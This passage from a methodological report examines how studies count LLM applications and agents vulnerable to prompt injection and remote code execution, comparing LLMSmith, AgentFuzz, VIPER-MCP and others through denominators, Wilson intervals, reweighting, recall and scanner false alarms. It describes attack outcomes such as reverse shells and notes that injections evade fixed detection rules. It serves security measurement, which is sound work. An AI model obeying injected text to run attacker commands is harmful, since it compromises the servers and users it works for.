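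Attackers have good reasons to send requests directly to a faulty endpoint instead of attacking through a prompt. A direct request needs no account, and a program can send it to thousands of addresses. A prompt is less reliable, and someone has to pay for every attempt. Few attackers need prompts while thousands of servers have flaws that are easier to exploit directly.

Attacks through a model are also harder to notice. CrowdSec could count 275 addresses because every attacker sent a similar, recognisable request. A prompt injection is ordinary text in a chat box or a spreadsheet, with no fixed wording for a detection rule to match. The application's owner may not keep a record of it either. Some of these attacks have probably gone unreported, especially those against single companies.

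Even for the direct route, these records give no infection rate. CISA's catalogue shows that attacks have happened but not how many servers were taken over, and CrowdSec counted the addresses that sent requests, whether or not the requests worked. According to Mascellino, Google found that attackers have exploited only a handful of the 1,500 AI-related flaws disclosed in 2026, and Google has yet to see anyone attack AI infrastructure through a flaw that was still unknown to its developers.

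## Calculating a rate and comparing studies

Attack records can't give a rate because nobody knows how many servers were at risk. A survey can, because it covers a known number of applications. However, a survey often has several totals that could be used as the denominator, and the choice of total can change the rate more than any improvement in the attacks.

### Four denominators for the same attacks

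In the LLMSmith survey, Liu and colleagues ran commands on 16 live applications, 13 of them white-box. The same study supports at least four percentages:

| Calculation | Rate | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 16 of 51 applications tested | 31% | On what share of the chosen applications did the team run commands? |
| 16 of 38 that did not break down | 42% | How often did the attack work on a functioning application? |
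| 16 of 20 that passed the computation test | 80% | If an application seemed to run code, how often would it run the team's commands? |
| 13 of 453 matching repositories | 3% | How many confirmed cases did the team have for every 100 repositories in its search results? |

The first two rates differ only in how they treat the 13 applications that failed with errors. The 31% rate includes them as not exploited, which is right for someone who wants to know how many of these websites an attacker could have taken over that week. The 42% rate excludes them, which is more useful to a developer whose own application works. If all 13 would have been vulnerable once repaired, the rate would be 29 of 51, or 57%.

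The 80% figure measures how often an application that passed the computation test in 2023 would also run an attacker's commands. It excludes applications that could not run code, so it doesn't measure how common the problem is. The figure would probably be lower today, because model providers now run code on their own machines.

The 3% is the least useful of the four, because the team never tested most of the 453 repositories. Some of the 13 cases also came from outside those repositories. In the study's first version, Liu and colleagues list 8 cases as white-box and 5 as "gray-box", meaning applications that the GitHub search could not collect and that the team found by keyword instead. Only 8 of the 453 repositories, or 1.8%, therefore led to a confirmed white-box case. Neither percentage is a vulnerability rate, because untested repositories cannot be counted as safe.

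The study's own rate for white-box applications, 58.3%, includes the one with SQL injection. For RCE alone it is 54% (13 of 24).

### Flaws, places in the code and applications

The choice of numerator can also mislead readers. In the AgentFuzz study, Liu and colleagues found 34 flaws at 828 places where an agent's code called a dangerous function. The flaws affected 4.1% of those places but 70% of the agents.

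Both percentages are correct. The 20 agents averaged 41 such places each. If every place had an independent 4.1% chance of being exploitable, an agent with 41 of them would have about an 82% chance of having at least one flaw. The actual share of agents with a flaw was lower because the flaws were concentrated in some agents, with seven in Bisheng alone.

With twice as many places, the same calculation gives 97%. The share of vulnerable agents can therefore rise because agents gain tools, even if developers write each tool as carefully as before.

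Another mistake is to divide flaws by applications and treat the result as the share of applications that are vulnerable, since one application can contain several flaws. ChainFuzzer's 365 flaws in 20 projects would come to 1,825%, which is clearly wrong because a share can't exceed 100%. The mistake is harder to notice when the result is small. VIPER-MCP's 106 flaws in 39,884 repositories come to 0.27%, which could be mistaken for the share of repositories with a flaw.

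Some collections of flaws can't be used to calculate a rate because they have no population to divide by. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents LiLCVE, a set of 116 flaws for testing whether language models can repair them. That many flaws could come from a very safe ecosystem or a very unsafe one. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that 37% of the security advisories it covers combine several kinds of weakness, such as prompt manipulation and unsafe handling of the model's output. This is a share of published advisories, so it can't show what share of applications is vulnerable.

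### Allowing for chance

The LLMSmith result is based on only 51 applications, so choosing a few different ones could have changed it noticeably. A confidence interval shows how large this uncertainty is. The Wilson interval is a good choice here because it works well with small samples and with rates near 0% or 100%.

Let n be the number of applications tested, p the share found vulnerable, and z a constant that sets the level of confidence, which is 1.96 for 95%. The interval runs from the centre minus the margin to the centre plus the margin:

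centre = (p + z²/(2n)) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 16 of 51, p is 0.3137 and z²/n is 3.84/51, or 0.0753. The centre is (0.3137 + 0.0377)/1.0753 = 0.327. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.00422 + 0.00037)/1.0753 = 0.123. The interval runs from 20% to 45%.

| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith, RCE in all applications (16 of 51) | 31% | 20–45% |
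| LLMSmith, RCE in white-box applications (13 of 24) | 54% | 35–72% |
| LLMSmith, RCE in black-box applications (3 of 27) | 11% | 4–28% |
| AgentFuzz, any flaw (14 of 20) | 70% | 48–85% |
| AgentFuzz, code or command injection (10 of 20) | 50% | 30–70% |

If a team repeatedly drew 51 applications at random from the same population and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the population's true rate.

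Many textbooks give a simpler formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 3 of 27, it gives a range from −1% to 23%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is probably too low. The formula is even worse when a team finds nothing. For 0 of 20, it gives exactly 0%, as if the team had proved the whole population safe, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

Other methods give slightly different ranges. The range of 62% to 98% given earlier for the 14 reverse shells comes from the so-called exact method, which tends to give wider ranges. The Wilson method gives 64% to 97%. The difference hardly matters here, but studies should be compared using the same method.

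If the rate is near 31%, a team needs to complete tests on about 330 applications to get an interval of 5 percentage points either way, or about 80 to get one of 10 points either way. A team that expects a quarter of its applications to be broken, as in the LLMSmith survey, needs to start with about 440 to complete 330.

### What the interval leaves out

The interval accounts for chance in drawing a sample but not for bias, and none of the surveys drew its applications at random. The LLMSmith team looked for applications likely to use risky functions. If it had tested 5,000 of them in the same way and again found 31%, the interval would shrink to about 30–32%. That would make the result look more trustworthy, but it could still be far too high for LLM applications in general.

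The formula also assumes that the applications are independent, which near-copies of one project are not. In an extreme case, if the 51 applications were 17 sets of three near-copies, the survey would contain only about as much information as 17 separate applications, and the interval would widen from 20–45% to about 15–55%.

AgentFuzz tested 20 agents that were among the most popular on GitHub. Because they weren't a random sample of all agents, the interval of 48–85% is the minimum uncertainty in applying the result to agents in general. The interval doesn't apply to the result for those 20 agents alone, which can be wrong only if the team missed or misjudged a flaw.

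### How the mix of applications changes the rate

LLMSmith's 31% is an average of two very different groups. The team found RCE in 54% of white-box applications and 11% of black-box ones, and the two intervals do not overlap. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many of each the team happened to test:

overall rate = (white-box share × white-box rate) + (black-box share × black-box rate)

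White-box applications were 24 of the 51, or 47%. Nobody knows their share among all deployed LLM applications, but the effect of different shares is easy to calculate:

| White-box share of the population | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| 80% | 46% |
| 47% (as in the survey) | 31% |
| 20% | 20% |
| 5% | 13% |

For the last row, 0.05 × 54.2% is 2.7%, and 0.95 × 11.1% is 10.6%, which add up to 13%. Most companies don't publish their source code, so the lower rows are probably more realistic for commercial products.

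Statisticians call this reweighting. It is simple and often worth doing, but the 13% is imprecise because almost all of it comes from the black-box group, in which the team exploited only three applications. The overall rate would be 6% at the low end of the black-box rate's interval and 29% at the high end.

Reweighting also corrects only for the trait used to set the weights. LLMSmith's white-box applications all had a risky function in their code, and most open-source LLM applications probably don't, so 54% is probably much too high for white-box applications in general. A better calculation would separate applications that run model-written code from those that don't, but the survey does not give a reliable count of each group.

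### Missed flaws

A team without the source code may overlook a flaw that a better attacker would find. The true rate is then higher than the measured one. If there are no false reports, the correction is:

true rate = measured rate ÷ share of vulnerable applications that the test finds

That share is the test's recall, and nobody has measured it for LLMSmith's black-box tests. The following figures are therefore hypothetical. The last column assumes a population with 5% white-box applications and leaves their rate at 54%:

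| If the black-box test finds | Vulnerable black-box applications | Black-box rate | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every vulnerable application | 3 of 27 | 11% | 13% |
| Half of them | 6 of 27 | 22% | 24% |
| A third of them | 9 of 27 | 33% | 34% |

The reasons the attacks failed limit how high the true rate could be. Of the 24 black-box applications that the team could not exploit, 9 could not run code, 2 ran it in the visitor's browser and 6 were broken. That leaves 7 working applications in which the team might have missed a flaw. If all 7 were vulnerable, as well as the 3 that the team exploited, the rate would be 10 of 27 (37%). It could be higher only if some of the broken applications were vulnerable or the team had misjudged what an application could do, which is possible without seeing the code.

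Missed flaws affect a count of vulnerable applications less than a count of flaws. AgentFuzz is known to have missed one flaw, in Devika, where it had already found another. Including the missed flaw would raise the number of flaws to 35 but leave the number of affected agents at 14. That number would rise only if AgentFuzz had also missed a flaw in one of the six agents that seemed safe.

### False alarms

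False reports push the rate up, and the effect is strongest when real flaws are rare. Sun and colleagues tested two other scanners on the same 260 MCP servers that they used for VIPER-MCP, half of them vulnerable and half safe:

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged | Safe servers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 (36%) | 56 of 130 (43%) |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | 35 of 130 (27%) | 32 of 130 (25%) |

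Cisco's scanner flagged vulnerable servers barely more often than safe ones, and MCPSafetyScanner flagged them less often. The comparison may be unfair to both scanners. VIPER-MCP had itself found the flaws in 67 of the vulnerable servers, and Sun and colleagues had to change MCPSafetyScanner's instructions to get a yes-or-no answer from it. Cisco's scanner also relies mainly on the descriptions of a server's tools, so it can't detect a flaw that exists only in the code.

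Suppose someone scans 1,000 servers, 10 of which are vulnerable. At these error rates, Cisco's scanner would flag about 3 of the 10 and 244 of the 990 safe ones. A report based on its output would put the rate at 25% when the true rate was 1%.

The standard of proof matters because a survey that counts unconfirmed warnings may be counting mostly false alarms. Checking a random sample of the warnings by hand is often enough to find out.

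### A 2024 study with results from 2023

The LLMSmith study appeared at a conference in October 2024, and people usually cite it with that year. Its framework results did change between the first version, from September 2023, and the conference version. Its application results did not:

| | September 2023 | October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks searched | 6 | 11 |
| Call chains | 38 | 51 |
| Framework flaws | 13 | 20 |
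| Applications tested | 51 | 51 |
| Applications exploited | 17 | 17 |
| Applications with RCE | 16 | 16 |
| Reverse shells | 14 | 14 |
| Applications with root access | 4 | 4 |
| Broken applications | 13 | 13 |

A new survey a year later would be very unlikely to match all six application figures. Some websites would have closed, and some owners had already added protection after the team's reports. The only change in the application results is that one white-box application moved from "could not run code" to "other".

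The search was apparently not repeated either, since both versions report 453 repositories even though their lists of the six functions differ. The first list includes a function from the Pandas-llm library, and the second has LangChain's `PALChain` instead. One of the lists is presumably wrong.

The later version does add details about the applications. It reports that 20 passed the computation test and 16 contacted the testers' machine, and it gives the number of RCE cases that needed persuasion or code evasion. It also describes three test questions, where the first version lists only the hash. The team may have gone back to some applications, or it may have reported old results in more detail. Either way, the 31% is best read as a figure for 2023.

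### The main studies side by side

| Study | Population | Unit and result | Flaw types | Proof required | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, HouYi | 36 applications from a directory | 31 applications (86%) | Prompt injection | The application returned the text that the attacker wanted | Each application's own, 2023 |
| Liu and colleagues, LLMSmith | 51 live web applications, many chosen for risky functions | 16 applications with RCE (31%), 1 with SQL injection | RCE and SQL injection | The attack worked on the live application | Each application's own, 2023 |
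| Liu and colleagues, AgentFuzz | 20 popular open-source agents | 14 agents (70%), 10 with code or command injection (50%) | Five types | The attack worked on a local copy | GPT-4o, 2025 |
| Shen and colleagues | 50 popular open-source projects | 221 flaws, 55 of them code or command injection | All types | Somebody had reported the flaw publicly | None, 2025 |
| He and colleagues, TaintP2X | 4,772 GitHub repositories | 75 repositories (1.6%) | Mostly code and command injection | A path in the code | None in the tested software, 2026 |
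| Wu and colleagues, ChainFuzzer | 20 open-source projects | 19 projects (95%) | Several, 55% code or command injection | A visible effect, or for commands, text reaching the dangerous function | GPT-5.1, 2026 |
| Sun and colleagues, VIPER-MCP | 39,884 repositories of MCP servers | 106 flaws | Command injection, file access and web requests | A visible effect, through a model | GPT-5.4, 2026 |
| Ananto and colleagues, ToFu | 273 working MCP servers | 118 servers (43%), at most 3 with command injection (1.1%) | Several, mostly unable to run code | A person confirmed the flaw | None called the tools, 2026 |

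No two rows have the same population, flaw types and standard of proof, so the rates don't show a trend over time. Selecting 31% from 2023, 70% from 2025 and 95% from 2026 would suggest a steep rise, but replacing the last figure with 1.6%, also from 2026, would suggest that the problem had almost gone away.

### Why 31% and 70% do not make a trend

The intervals for LLMSmith's 31% and AgentFuzz's 70% do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. The studies differ in so many other ways, however, that time is not needed to explain it. Making them more alike, one step at a time, changes the comparison completely:

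| Cases counted | LLMSmith | AgentFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| All flaws, as published | 33% (17 of 51) | 70% (14 of 20) |
| Only flaws that run code or commands | 31% (16 of 51) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| The same, only where the testers could read the source code | 54% (13 of 24) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| The same, without broken applications | 76% (13 of 17) | 50% (10 of 20) |

AgentFuzz's figure stays at 50% in the last two rows because all the agents it tested were open-source and its team had set up each one.

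The gap has disappeared by the third row. In the fourth row, the older study has the higher rate, but its interval (53–90%) overlaps with AgentFuzz's (30–70%). The data are compatible with a rise, a fall or no change.

Even the figures in the last row aren't directly comparable. The two teams chose their applications by different rules, the models were different, and one team attacked public websites while the other attacked local copies.

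To measure a trend, a team would have to choose applications by the same rule at both dates and attack them in the same way. Each survey would need roughly 240 applications to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 31% to 20%. Repeating LLMSmith with another 51 applications would probably miss a fall of that size.

If the second survey reused the attack prompts from 2023, it might find fewer vulnerable applications only because newer models recognise old tricks. With new prompts, it would be testing a stronger attacker. The best solution is to run both sets and report the results separately.

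### A checklist for a new figure

1. **Unit:** Does the percentage refer to flaws, repositories, software packages, servers or live applications?
2. **Selection:** How did the team find them, and how many did it drop along the way?
3. **Untested cases:** Did the team count broken or untested applications as safe?
4. **Flaw types:** How many cases remain after removing those that don't let an attacker run code?
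5. **Proof:** Did the team find a path, see its text reach a dangerous function, or run a command? Whose machine ran it?
6. **Attacker:** Could a stranger have supplied the text, or did the test need an account, a malicious tool or the user's own request?
7. **Conditions:** When did the team run the test, with which model, and how many times did it try?
8. **Errors:** Did anyone check a sample of both the reported flaws and the cases that seemed safe?
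9. **Chance:** What is the 95% interval, and are the applications independent enough for it to mean much?
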